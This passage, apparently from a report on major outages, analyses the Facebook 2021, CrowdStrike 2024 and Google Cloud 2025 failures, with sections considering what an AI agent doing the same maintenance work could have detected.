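After the release, the agent would have been locked out of the same login as the engineers, and the rollback plan would have taken too long. Ending the outage quickly required permission to switch off a security product for every customer. At 14:02 the whole team turned to Graham-Cumming for that decision, and the agent would probably have had to wait for it too.

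## Facebook, October 2021: a maintenance command cut off the network and the tools to repair it

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Like the 2017 S3 outage, this one began with a maintenance command. Facebook's engineers lost their normal and emergency access at the same time and had to travel to the data centres, whereas Cloudflare's engineers had got past their own failed login in five minutes in 2019.

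Madory (2021), in *Facebook's historic outage, explained*, called this the largest communications outage in history, at more than 1.2 trillion person-minutes. That figure is the length of the outage multiplied by the 3.5 billion users Facebook claimed, so it includes people who were asleep.

### The command and the audit tool

Facebook's large data centres hold millions of machines that store data and do the heavy computing. Smaller facilities around the world connect to internet providers. The backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, joins all these sites. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest small facility, then over the backbone to a data centre, and the answer returns the same way.

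Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router. During one such job, the company ran a command to assess available backbone capacity worldwide, according to the report Facebook published the next day. The command took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool should have stopped it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

The title of a later talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, describes the effect more exactly. Engineers drain a router by moving its traffic elsewhere before they work on it. This is routine for one router, but if every router drains at once, the traffic has nowhere to go. Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure who wrote Facebook's report, gave the talk at @Scale (2022), an engineering conference. Richard (2022) later used the same title and blamed configuration changes that came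 from routine maintenance commands.

Facebook has never published the command or described the bug, and its spokesman told Communications of the ACM that the company had nothing to add to its report. It is unclear how a command for assessing capacity drained routers. Someone may have entered a wrong input, as at S3, or the command may have done more than its users realised. It is also uncertain whether a person issued it, because Facebook's report attributes the outage to "the system that manages our global backbone network capacity".

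Fred Cohen, a security consultant interviewed by the magazine, called Facebook negligent. He argued that all tools have bugs, so an action with such large consequences needs more than one safeguard. Facebook's report mentions no safeguard except the audit tool. Extra cables would not have helped either. Meta's *10x backbone* (2025) describes two separate backbone networks, but whatever the layout was in 2021, the company lost all its backbone connections.

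A limit on scale could have provided a second safeguard. *Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) describes a scheduler for a large backbone that caps how many operations can run at once within a group of devices and simulates whether the remaining capacity would still exceed demand. A command to drain every router should fail both checks, whatever its purpose, but only if it goes through the scheduler. On the network in Subraveti's slides, some teams had worked outside the scheduler, and engineers had accidentally decommissioned circuits that were still in use.

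### A health rule that assumed another site would be working

The smaller facilities also run Facebook's DNS servers, which withdraw their BGP advertisements when they cannot reach the data centres. Many sites advertise the same DNS addresses, and routers deliver each query to one of them.

If a digger cuts the cable between a facility in Madrid and the backbone, the DNS servers there still work, but they may direct people to a site that cannot fetch their messages. The servers withdraw their advertisements without waiting for an engineer to spot the fault. Routers then send the queries to another city with a working connection, and most users notice nothing.

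When the whole backbone went down, every site failed the test and withdrew its advertisements. The test checks the connection between a site and the data centres, so a failure could mean a fault at either end or anywhere between. The rule that a failing site withdraws its advertisements rests on the unstated assumption that some other site will be working.

Facebook could have exempted a few sites from the rule so that some DNS servers always stayed reachable. Like the capacity floor that AWS added after the S3 outage, this would have prevented an automatic process from removing the last working part of a service. DNS queries from the rest of the internet would have received answers, and some of Facebook's internal tools might have kept working, but the apps would still have been down because they needed the data centres.

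### What others could see from outside

Several companies measured the outage independently. Kentik, the network monitoring company where Madory worked, saw Facebook's traffic collapse at 15:39 UTC. Medina (2021), in *Facebook Outage Analysis*, reported that Facebook withdrew the routes to hundreds of its address ranges in the same minute and restored almost all of them immediately, but the routes to its DNS servers stayed down. A large internet provider's routing table held 309 of Facebook's address ranges at noon and 259 at 16:00, and nearly all the missing ones covered DNS servers.

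The withdrawal took several minutes to spread. In *Facebook Down and Out in BGPlay*, Davies replayed the route changes for one of Facebook's four DNS addresses and found that the last known path to it vanished at 15:53:47. Two minutes earlier, Martinho, Strickx and their colleagues at Cloudflare had opened an incident because they suspected a fault in their own DNS resolver.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Who measured it |
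|---|---|---|
| 15:39 | Facebook's traffic collapsed and its routes changed | Madory; Medina |
| About 15:50 | Cloudflare's resolver could no longer find facebook.com | Martinho and Strickx |
| 15:53:47 | The last path to one DNS address vanished | Davies |
| About 21:00 | Routes to the DNS servers began to return | Madory; Davies |
| 21:20 | Cloudflare's resolver could find facebook.com again | Martinho and Strickx |
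| About 22:45 | Most users could reach Facebook | Medina |

These measurements support Facebook's claim that the backbone failed before DNS did. Medina's company recorded connection errors around the world just before the DNS servers became unreachable, and again after they returned. One broader route, which covered two of the four DNS addresses, stayed up throughout, but queries that followed it reached the edge of Facebook's network and stopped there. Medina had seen the same pattern in a 2019 Google outage, when maintenance shut down the controllers for part of Google's internal network and engineers could not reach them because the engineers' access depended on the same network.

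The outside evidence contains no information about the command or the audit tool. Facebook's DNS servers withdrew their routes as designed, but routes can also disappear by mistake, as when a clean-up job at Cloudflare withdrew some in 2026.

### The extra load on other companies' DNS servers

The owner of a domain name chooses how long resolvers may store its address. Facebook had chosen 300 seconds, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Facebook Outage of 2021*. Short periods let a company redirect its users quickly, but they also meant that the stored copies of Facebook's addresses expired within minutes. Huston (2021), chief scientist at APNIC, which manages internet addresses for the Asia-Pacific region, points out in *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* that with periods of a day or more, few users would notice a brief loss of the DNS servers.

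Facebook could not have switched to an outside DNS company during the outage. The records that list the servers for facebook.com can be cached for 48 hours, so some users would have kept trying the dead servers for up to two days. Amazon kept its DNS records with two outside companies at the time, so it could lose one and remain reachable.

Huston also explains why the failure produced so many queries. If a DNS server replies that a name does not exist, the resolver can pass that answer on and the lookup ends. Facebook's servers did not reply, so each resolver tried every server address it had and then returned a general error. That error means roughly that another resolver might succeed, so the user's device asked the next resolver on its list, which went through the same steps.

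Verisign, which runs the servers for names ending in .com and .net, normally answered about 7,000 queries a second for Facebook's three main names. During the outage the rate reached 900,000. Verisign said it could handle the load, and Cloudflare's resolver kept answering most of its queries in under 10 milliseconds. Martinho and Strickx warned that other platforms might see delays.

Verisign engineers later wrote a change to the DNS standard to reduce this effect. *Negative Caching of DNS Resolution Failures* (Wessels, Carroll and Thomas, 2023) requires resolvers to remember for a while that a lookup has failed, which had been optional when servers did not respond. A draft published by the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, cites the Facebook outage and the rise from 7,000 to 900,000 queries.

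### Both ways in were down

Facebook's engineers could not connect to the data centres because the network was down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Their out-of-band access, a separate network for emergencies, had also failed. Facebook did not say why. The emergency network may have shared some cables with the main one, or its login may have needed DNS, but these are guesses.

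The company therefore sent engineers to the data centres. Facebook had designed these sites to be hard to enter, and the routers and other hardware to be hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to activate the security procedures that would let them work on the machines. They could not confirm the cause and restore the backbone until they had done so.

Popular Science's *What we know about why Facebook went down* (2021) relayed a New York Times report that employees had trouble entering offices and conference rooms because their badges were failing, and that this kept security engineers out of server rooms. A version that circulated on the day of the outage had weaker sourcing. De Bruyn (2021), in *massive facebook outage presently*, passed on a reporter's tweet about a phone call with one unnamed employee, and a post on Schneier on Security, *Facebook Is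 Down* (2021), introduced its account of the badges with "What I heard".

The story of failed badges is plausible, because badge readers that check a central server would fail in such an outage and the Times had spoken to several employees. But Facebook's report does not mention badges. It attributes the delay at the data centres to deliberate security measures, which would have slowed engineers even if their badges had worked.

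### Restarting slowly

After restoring the backbone, Facebook increased the load on its systems in steps. Individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return of all users and services could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. It could also have overwhelmed caches, which store frequently used data to reduce the load on the main databases. Services came back without another large failure, though Madory saw long delays on WhatsApp as perhaps a billion people tried to reconnect.

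Facebook says that bringing back large amounts of load went well because its engineers had practised it in "storm" drills, in which the company deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. But they had never run a drill in which the whole backbone failed. Such a drill, if safe to run, might have shown that the emergency network failed along with the normal one. The region drills could not show this because they left the backbone up, so the engineers could still get in.

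### Was the security worth the delay?

Janardhan wrote that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This is reasonable for the buildings, because weaker physical security would expose every data centre all the time to speed up recovery from an outage that may happen once in many years. Facebook did not say how many of the six hours the security procedures took, so outsiders can't work out how much they delayed the recovery.

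The argument is weaker for the network as a whole. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that, by Facebook's account, a hacker who got inside could have brought down the entire network with a single router command, which strong doors would not prevent. The delay at the doors mattered only because both remote routes had failed. A truly independent emergency network would have made the hardening less of an obstacle to repair without removing any of it, though it would also give intruders another way in.

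Meta (2022) later described BellJar, a system for testing whether a service can recover when everything around it is broken. Engineers start the service on machines cut off from all other systems except those they believe it needs. If it doesn't start, they have missed a dependency. Some permission checks, for example, had made emergency tools depend on the company's web servers. Engineers also tended to forget that DNS is a remote system that can fail, so Meta was changing many of its tools to accept numerical addresses as well as names. The article does not mention the 2021 outage, so it is unclear how much of this work the outage prompted.

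Such dependencies can return after engineers have removed them. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, describe a faulty release of Meta's scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs in a data centre. The scheduler wrongly shut down programs, including a data store it needed. It then failed, so engineers could not undo the release in the normal way. A separate scheduler should have managed that store, but that had changed without anyone noticing. Because Meta had released the new version in stages, the failure affected only one data centre. Engineers moved users elsewhere and restarted the scheduler with BellJar's emergency tools, which they now practise using in mandatory drills. A notice from @Scale dates what appears to be the same incident to March 2025.

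### An agent with the same maintenance job

An agent would have received a command whose stated purpose was to measure something. Operators may well let an agent run such commands without asking, because a measurement should leave the network unchanged. The agent could have read the command's code or documentation to see whether it could change router settings, or tried it on a single router first. Facebook has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether either step would have been enough. A test on one router would have missed a fault that appeared only when the command covered the whole network.

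The audit tool would have added false reassurance. A broken audit tool and a working one both allow harmless commands, so the agent could not have noticed the bug in ordinary use. To find it, the agent would have had to submit a command the tool should reject, on a test network, and few operators would expect that as part of a maintenance job.

The later steps in the failure were easier to discover in principle. Facebook's engineers had written the rule for withdrawing DNS routes, and the company had some record of what its internal tools depended on. But Meta says that before BellJar, its engineers worked out the order for restarting systems by searching wikis, interviewing experienced colleagues and reading old code changes. An agent could have searched the same documents, some of them out of date, but it could not have looked up how the emergency network behaved without the backbone, because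 nobody had tried running it that way.

Once the command ran, the agent would have lost its connection to the routers and could not have undone the damage. Google advises that changes that might lock operators out should revert automatically unless someone confirms them in time, which could have helped here. Each router could have restored its own settings without outside contact, and the DNS servers would presumably have advertised their routes again once they could reach the data centres. But the agent would have had to set the timer before running the command, and it would have had little reason to do so for a measurement.

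## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a detection update crashed Windows computers around the world

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Unlike Facebook's engineers in 2021, CrowdStrike's engineers kept access to their own systems. But withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed, because many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction.

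CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack using a program called the sensor, which runs on each one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the sensor works and how a mismatch between two numbers, 20 and 21, caused the crashes.

### Slow code and fast data

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls everything else on the computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies put software there. Kernel software can monitor activity across the whole machine and can start before malware that loads early. It may also handle heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder for attackers to switch off, even if they have administrator rights.

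CrowdStrike released changes to the sensor's code gradually. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company ran automated and manual tests on each version, then released it to its own machines, to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also put each Windows version through Microsoft's certification programme for kernel software.

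Attackers change their methods faster than this process allows. The sensor therefore takes many of its detection rules from data files called channel files. CrowdStrike updated these files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). It did not release them in stages, and customers who had chosen an older sensor version still received the latest rules.

As CrowdStrike stresses, a channel file is configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver", but code in the kernel reads the file and acts on it. The certification tests used the channel files current at the time, so they could not show how the sensor would handle a rule CrowdStrike wrote months later.

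### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

Windows programs can exchange data through named pipes, a normal feature that attackers also use. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which could check pipes for suspicious use. When a program creates a pipe, Windows notifies the sensor, which puts information about the event in a list. A component called the Content Interpreter then compares the list with the rules in channel file 291.

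Each rule has numbered fields, and each field describes the value the interpreter should look for. A definition file specified 21 fields for named-pipe rules, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm and went unnoticed for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts anything, so the interpreter did not need to read the value.

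| Date in 2024 | Event | Field 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February | CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases | Wildcard |
| 28 February | CrowdStrike released sensor 7.11 | No rules in use yet |
| 5 March | The new feature passed a stress test | Any value accepted |
| 5 March | CrowdStrike published the first rule | Wildcard |
| 8 to 24 April | CrowdStrike published three more rules | Wildcard |
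| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike published two more rules | One rule looked for a particular value |

A simpler example shows what happened next. Suppose a program stores three temperatures, 18, 21 and 19, side by side in memory, followed by a door code, 4471. If someone requests the fourth temperature, a program that checks the length of the list will report an error, but one without that check will return 4471.

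The interpreter had no such check. Its list also held the memory addresses of the 20 values. When it needed the 21st, it read past the end of the list and treated what it found there as an address. In the crash record that CrowdStrike published, this was the start of the entry describing the first value. The code did check that the address was not empty, and it wasn't, but it did not point to valid memory, so trying to read from it crashed Windows.

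The update only contained a rule for checking a 21st value, which the sensor's code should have supplied. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) makes the update sound like the source of that value by saying that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21.

Most of these details come from CrowdStrike, which had reasons to present itself well. Microsoft examined crash reports from customers' computers and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had read beyond valid memory and opened file 291, but did not trace how the file led to the error. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competitor, told TechTarget that he did not think CrowdStrike was being completely transparent (Rob Wright and Alex Culafi, *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*). But the published crash record supports CrowdStrike's central claim, because it shows 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid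 one.

### Why every check passed

Before publishing a rule, CrowdStrike checked it with a tool called the Content Validator. The validator compared the rule with the definition file, which listed 21 fields, so it approved a rule that used field 21. The screen where CrowdStrike's engineers wrote rules was generated from the same file, so it let them fill in that field. Neither tool checked how many values the sensor supplied.

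The validator used the definition file as its standard, so it could have caught an engineer filling in field 22 but not an error in the file itself. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator. Facebook's audit tool failed in 2021 because of a bug, but CrowdStrike's validator could have done every comparison correctly and still approved the rule.

The 12 automated test cases checked that information about pipes reached the right place and set off the right alerts. They used hand-picked data that always had a wildcard in field 21. CrowdStrike ran the tests on each build of the sensor, but they could not reveal a fault in field 21 because they never read it.

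CrowdStrike's stress test measured how much a new feature slowed the computer and how many detections it produced. The test used a special rule that matched any possible value. This is a sensible way to create a heavy load, but such a rule is the least likely to show that one value is missing. CrowdStrike ran the test only when it introduced a feature, so it never stress-tested the July rules.

As a further safeguard, CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to handle problems in a channel file without crashing. Programmers often do this by wrapping risky code in an error handler, which takes over if something fails. But according to the Windows debugging tool's description, this fault "cannot be protected by try-except", the usual error handler in Windows, so only a check before the read could have prevented the crash.

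### Why the computers could not repair themselves

If a word processor reads memory it should not, Windows closes it and other programs keep running. Kernel code runs with the highest level of trust, and Windows can do little to contain its mistakes. Microsoft explains that such code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", so Windows stopped the whole computer and displayed its blue error screen.

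Restarting often did not help, because the sensor had saved the channel file to disk. The sensor loaded early in startup, read the same file, and crashed again when Windows next notified it about a pipe. Programs use pipes all the time, so this could happen quickly.

CrowdStrike rolled back the update, and from 05:27 UTC its servers sent out a good version of the file. Computers that connected for the first time after that were not affected. A crashing computer had to start, connect to the internet and download the new file before it crashed again. *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (CrowdStrike, 2024) gave a manual workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough. Although CrowdStrike could send the new file to millions of machines within minutes, customers had to repair these machines one by one.

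CrowdStrike's system for sending updates still worked, but the crashed computers could no longer receive updates from it. To recover by themselves, the computers would have needed to keep the previous version of the detection file and return to it after a failed start.

### How many computers, and for how long

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the day after the crash, estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines were affected, less than one percent of the total. The harm was out of proportion to that share because many organisations that run essential services used CrowdStrike. *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, lists airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency telephone lines among those affected, and Channel Dive adds stock markets and government agencies. Mac and Linux computers kept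 working because they don't use file 291.

The first reports came from Australia, where it was early afternoon in the east, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. Microsoft said it had engaged more than 5,000 support engineers and released a recovery tool.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its pre-update level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the second figure was close to normal. Both figures count all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, although ITPro describes the first as the share of affected devices that had recovered. If half the computers had crashed, 97% would mean that 94% of the crashed ones were back. Some companies took weeks to finish recovering.

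ITPro reports an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to affected companies. Channel Dive reports more than $5 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so the two figures may come from the same estimate. Delta Air Lines says it lost about $500 million. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026), Delta cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, while United Airlines cancelled about 1,500. Both airlines had received the same file, so some of the difference must come from how they recovered. ITPro reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

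### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published on 6 August, lists six findings, each with at least one fix.

| Finding | Fix |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the definition with the code when CrowdStrike built the sensor | The build tools count the inputs (in use from 27 July) |
| The interpreter did not check the length of its list | Add the check and supply all 21 values (due by 9 August) |
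| The test data always had a wildcard in field 21 | Test every field with a specific value (done) |
| The validator relied on the definition file | Allow only wildcards in field 21 (done); check rules against the values the sensor really supplies (due by 19 August) |
| CrowdStrike did not test each new rule in the interpreter | Test every new rule before release (done) |
| Rules did not go out in stages | Release to a canary group, then to wider groups; let customers choose when and where rules arrive (done) |

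The length check is the strongest protection against this kind of crash because it works whatever upstream mistake made the list too short. With the length check alone, the July rule would still have been useless, because the sensor would have had no 21st value to compare. But a rule that fails to detect an attack does far less harm than one that crashes a hospital's computers.

Staged delivery to even a small canary group would almost certainly have revealed the problem, because the July file crashed ordinary Windows computers during normal operation. The operator needs to watch for canary computers that stop reporting as well as those that send error reports, because a crashed computer may be unable to send one.

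Customers who delay a rule update are without its protection until they install it. The July update, for example, was meant to detect pipes that attackers had recently begun using. Customers also have to decide which computers can wait, often without knowing what the rules do. CrowdStrike began publishing release notes for rule updates to help them decide.

CrowdStrike wrote that the scenario with file 291 is "now incapable of recurring". Like Cloudflare's claim about its new matching library, this one is credible because it is narrow. The company also checked that none of its other rule templates had the wrong number of inputs.

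### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft's 2024 analysis recommended keeping only a small component in the kernel to collect information and block threats, and doing more complicated work, such as reading rule files, in user mode, where ordinary programs run. This design would have contained the fault, because Windows could restart the user-mode part if a rule file crashed it. Microsoft had already moved its own code for reading font files out of the kernel.

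Security companies could not easily follow this advice, because Windows let their software do less in user mode. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on the design of Windows, told Channel Dive that a kernel driver can stop a harmful program before it does anything, while software in user mode may learn about it too late. Jeff Tang, an independent consultant, said that security software in user mode has no more power than the malware it is trying to stop, so the malware can try to stop it too. Yosifovich considered it almost impossible to leave the kernel completely without a major redesign or weaker products.

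Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer ways of releasing updates, and later announced that it would require them to release updates gradually. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2025), it planned to give selected companies an early version of a new platform for security products in July 2025. Microsoft's *What's next* announced that the platform became available to all on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft claims only that the platform reduces reliance on kernel components.

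ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains that the first version lets security products monitor and block activity involving files, running programs, the Windows settings database and certain internal objects. Windows handles the work in the kernel itself. It also includes a way to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, which the computers in 2024 lacked. But security companies still have to rebuild their products to use the platform, and a faulty rule could still freeze the security software or block the wrong thing. CrowdStrike is one of Microsoft's partners in the project, as OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) notes.

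### The lawsuits

CrowdStrike's share price fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, and shareholders sued. Citing former employees, they alleged that the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case, mainly because the shareholders had not plausibly shown that CrowdStrike intended to deceive investors. He allowed them to try to amend their complaint. In June 2025 the same judge had dismissed a suit by airline passengers because, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims. The passengers appealed.

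Neither ruling decided whether CrowdStrike had tested its updates carefully enough. That question is more central to Delta's case, most of which a Georgia judge allowed to go ahead in May 2025. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, and both cases were still pending in June 2026. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their offers of help.

The American government closed its investigation into Delta's treatment of passengers without imposing a penalty, according to The Straits Times' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that United sued the insurer Homesite over a $5 million share of the airline's losses, after seven other insurers had paid.

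### What an agent could have found by counting

CrowdStrike said it trusted the July rules because the validator had approved them, a stress test had passed and four earlier updates had worked. An agent assigned to publish the rules would have had the same evidence and would probably have trusted them too.

Counting the 21 fields in the definition file and the 20 values in the code that builds the list could have revealed the mismatch. This comparison requires no understanding of named pipes or attacks. CrowdStrike developed an automatic version on the day of the outage, although by then its engineers knew roughly where to look.

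The agent might not have had access to the sensor's code, because programmers build the sensor and detection engineers write rules using the fields they are given. Even with access, the agent would have had little reason to count the fields, because checking rules was the validator's job. It would first have had to find out that the validator compared the rules only with the definition file, not with the sensor.

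An easier test would have been to load the new file on a spare Windows computer running the current sensor and create a named pipe, which would have crashed the computer. The tester would have needed permission to delay the release by a few minutes, but not access to the code or any suspicion about field 21. The validator's approval and the earlier successes made the test look unnecessary.

The four earlier updates showed that delivery worked and that rules using the other fields did not crash the sensor, but they provided no evidence about field 21. Their rules had a wildcard in that field, so they would have worked whether or not the sensor had a fault that appeared only when it read field 21. More updates like these would have provided no evidence about field 21 either, however many computers received them.

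Without seeing the sensor's code, an agent could have noticed this by comparing the new rules with the four old ones and listing anything that appeared for the first time. The list would have included a specific value in field 21. Google's outage in June 2025 also involved code that had never run on the data that broke it. A first use of this kind is a good reason to try a change on one machine, even when the change is small and every previous one has worked.

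## Google Cloud, June 2025: blank fields in a policy stopped services in every region

On 12 June 2025, a policy with blank fields crashed the system that approves requests to Google Cloud. As with CrowdStrike's update, the change was only data, but it triggered code that had never run. Google had released that code region by region two weeks earlier without problems.

The outage lasted about three hours. More than 70 Google Cloud products and ten of Google's office products, including Gmail and Google Docs, returned errors, according to the status posts collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). CNN reported trouble at Spotify and Discord the same afternoon, in a story carried by The Atlanta Voice. Servers customers were already renting kept running.

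### The system that approves each request

To store a file or start a server on Google Cloud, a program sends a request to an API (application programming interface), the set of commands a service accepts from other programs. Google's Service Control has to approve the request first. According to Google Cloud's documentation, one step checks whether the service's policies allow the operation, and a separate step tries to allocate part of the customer's quota.

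Google runs Service Control separately in each region, and each region has its own database of quotas and policies. This limits the damage from a broken machine or a bad release. But Google manages quotas globally, so it copies each new policy to every regional database almost instantly.

### Code by region, data everywhere at once

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full. On 29 May, Google added a feature for additional quota checks to Service Control. The new code ran only if a policy called for it, and no such policy arrived during the rollout.

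| | New code | Policy with blank fields |
|---|---|---|
| Release | From 29 May | 12 June, about 10:45 am Pacific time |
| Spread | Region by region | Every region within seconds |
| What engineers could observe | No problems, because the faulty part did not run | Crashes in every region |

Google has not published the policy, but an invented one shows how a blank field can crash a program. Suppose each policy sets the number of requests a customer may make per day. The program compares the day's count with that limit to decide whether to allow another request. If the limit is blank, the program has nothing to compare the count with. It can then crash unless its code specifies what to do, such as use a standard limit or reject the policy.

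Google's code did not handle the blank fields. Unlike CrowdStrike's code, it did not check for null pointers, which are references that lead to no value. Service Control crashed when it followed one, and each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout. Each region looked healthy, so Google moved on to the next, but the healthy regions provided no evidence about the new checks. If the blank policy had arrived on the first day of the rollout, it would presumably have crashed Service Control only in the few regions that already had the new code, but by 12 June every region had it.

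The staged rollout could have tested the new checks only if Google had added a policy that used them while the code was still in one region. Even then, the test might have missed the fault if the policy had no blank fields.

### Would a feature flag have caught it?

A feature flag is a switch inside a program that lets operators release new code without turning it on, then enable it for a few customers or regions at a time. Google normally starts with its own internal projects. The new quota checks had no flag, and Google said that if they had, it would have caught the fault before the code reached customers.

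Hochstein doubts this, because the fault had not appeared in two weeks of live use. His doubt is reasonable, since turning on a flag would not have run the faulty code unless somebody also wrote a policy that used it. If Google had enabled the flag everywhere after a week or two without problems, the policy with blank fields would have caused the same crash. The flag would have helped if the checks had still been off in most regions on 12 June, or if turning them on had prompted engineers to test them with a real policy.

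A flag also moves some of the risk to the moment an operator turns it on. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter used by all of Google's Gemini AI models enabled a code path that worked badly with certain requests. According to Google Cloud, customers got errors for nearly two hours while engineers found the change, rolled it back and added capacity. Google did not say whether the change involved a feature flag. It promised to add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts.

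### The emergency switch

The new quota code had an emergency switch, which Google calls a red button, for turning off the part of Service Control that served the new policies. Hochstein wonders why Google gave the code a red button but no feature flag, since other companies usually build such switches with feature flags.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The switch was ready to send out about 25 minutes after the outage began and reached every region within 40. In 2019, Cloudflare's global terminate restored traffic about two minutes after an engineer used it. Google did not explain why its switch took longer, or why engineers did not correct the policy itself. A corrected version might have reached every region as quickly as the faulty one did.

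Orosz (2025), in *Why reliability is hard at scale*, estimates that feature flags could have shortened the outage by two thirds. That would mean recovery in about an hour, which seems optimistic for the largest regions, where restarting caused further problems.

### The restart overloaded a database

After the red button stopped the crashes, Service Control's many tasks (running copies of the program) restarted together in some of the larger regions and overloaded the database that held the policies. The overload was worst in us-central1, Google's region in Iowa. According to Google's preliminary account, every other region had recovered by 12:48 pm, but Iowa took an hour longer.

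A standard defence against this kind of retry surge is randomised exponential backoff. Suppose 1,000 tasks request data from a database at the same moment and it fails under the load. If they all try again one second later, the database fails again. With backoff, each task waits a random time before trying again, and the longest possible wait doubles after each failure, from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and 16. By the fifth wait, the 1,000 requests are spread over 16 seconds, or about 60 a second.

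Service Control did not have this protection. Google's engineers did a similar job by hand, limiting how quickly new tasks could start and sending some traffic to databases that serve several regions. AWS had restarted Kinesis slowly for a similar reason in 2020.

Hochstein points out that a system behaves differently during recovery than in normal operation, and that this is hard to test. Until 12 June, Google may never have had to restart all of Service Control in Iowa at once. Some products then had backlogs to clear, and Google declared the last of them, a service for running AI models, fully recovered at 6:18 pm.

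Google first told customers about the outage at 11:46 am, about an hour after it began, because the system behind its public status page had failed too. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost their alarms along with their services.

### Failing open or failing closed

When a check can't run, a system can fail open, letting the request through, or fail closed, refusing it. Outside companies that use Google Cloud's Service Control can choose either behavior for when their servers cannot reach it. But for requests to allocate quota, Google's *Service Control API* requires callers to fail open on server errors, which Google may send deliberately to ensure the system's reliability.

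It is unclear whether Google's own systems, which rejected customers' requests on 12 June, were supposed to follow that rule. Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that requests can continue when a check breaks. Orosz agrees that failing open would have reduced the impact. Failing open does little harm when the check is on quotas, since some customers might exceed their limits for an hour. It would be much more dangerous for a check on permissions, because strangers might read private files. Google did not say exactly which checks would fail open.

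Google also promised to spread globally copied data in steps, "regardless of the business need" for speed, which would directly address the difference between the two speeds. Hochstein asks whether regions that hold different versions of a policy could cause a future outage. Neither of Google's lists of fixes explicitly includes a check that rejects a policy with blank fields when it is written. Such a check would be simpler than either of these changes.

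### How the outage reached Cloudflare

Cloudflare's outage that day came from a different kind of dependency, its reliance on a supplier. A Cloudflare representative told CNN that "a limited number of services at Cloudflare use Google Cloud". *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025), the company's own report, described failures across a large set of critical products. Both can be true, because many Cloudflare products relied on one product that relied on Google.

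That product was Workers KV, which stores small pieces of data under names (keys) and delivers them quickly around the world. Each Cloudflare location keeps copies of only recently used data. The full set was in a central store that ran partly on an outside cloud, even though Cloudflare described Workers KV as having no single point of failure because it runs independently in each location. During the outage, about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed. The rest succeeded, mostly because a nearby copy existed.

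| Cloudflare product | What it needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Access, which controls logins to companies' internal tools | Policies and user identities in Workers KV | Every login based on a person's identity |
| Gateway, which filters employees' internet traffic | User identities in Workers KV | Connections through its proxy |
| WARP, which connects devices to Cloudflare's network | Access and Workers KV | All new connections |
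| Workers AI, which runs AI models | Settings and routing data in Workers KV | Every request |
| AutoRAG, which searches documents with AI | Workers AI | The whole product |

Some products failed even though they depended on Workers KV only indirectly. All requests to Browser Rendering, which runs web browsers for other programs, failed because it depended on Browser Isolation, which depended on Gateway and Access, which depended on Workers KV. Cloudflare's DNS service, its web application firewall and the network that carries customers' web traffic kept working, apart from some delays and errors in a few cities.

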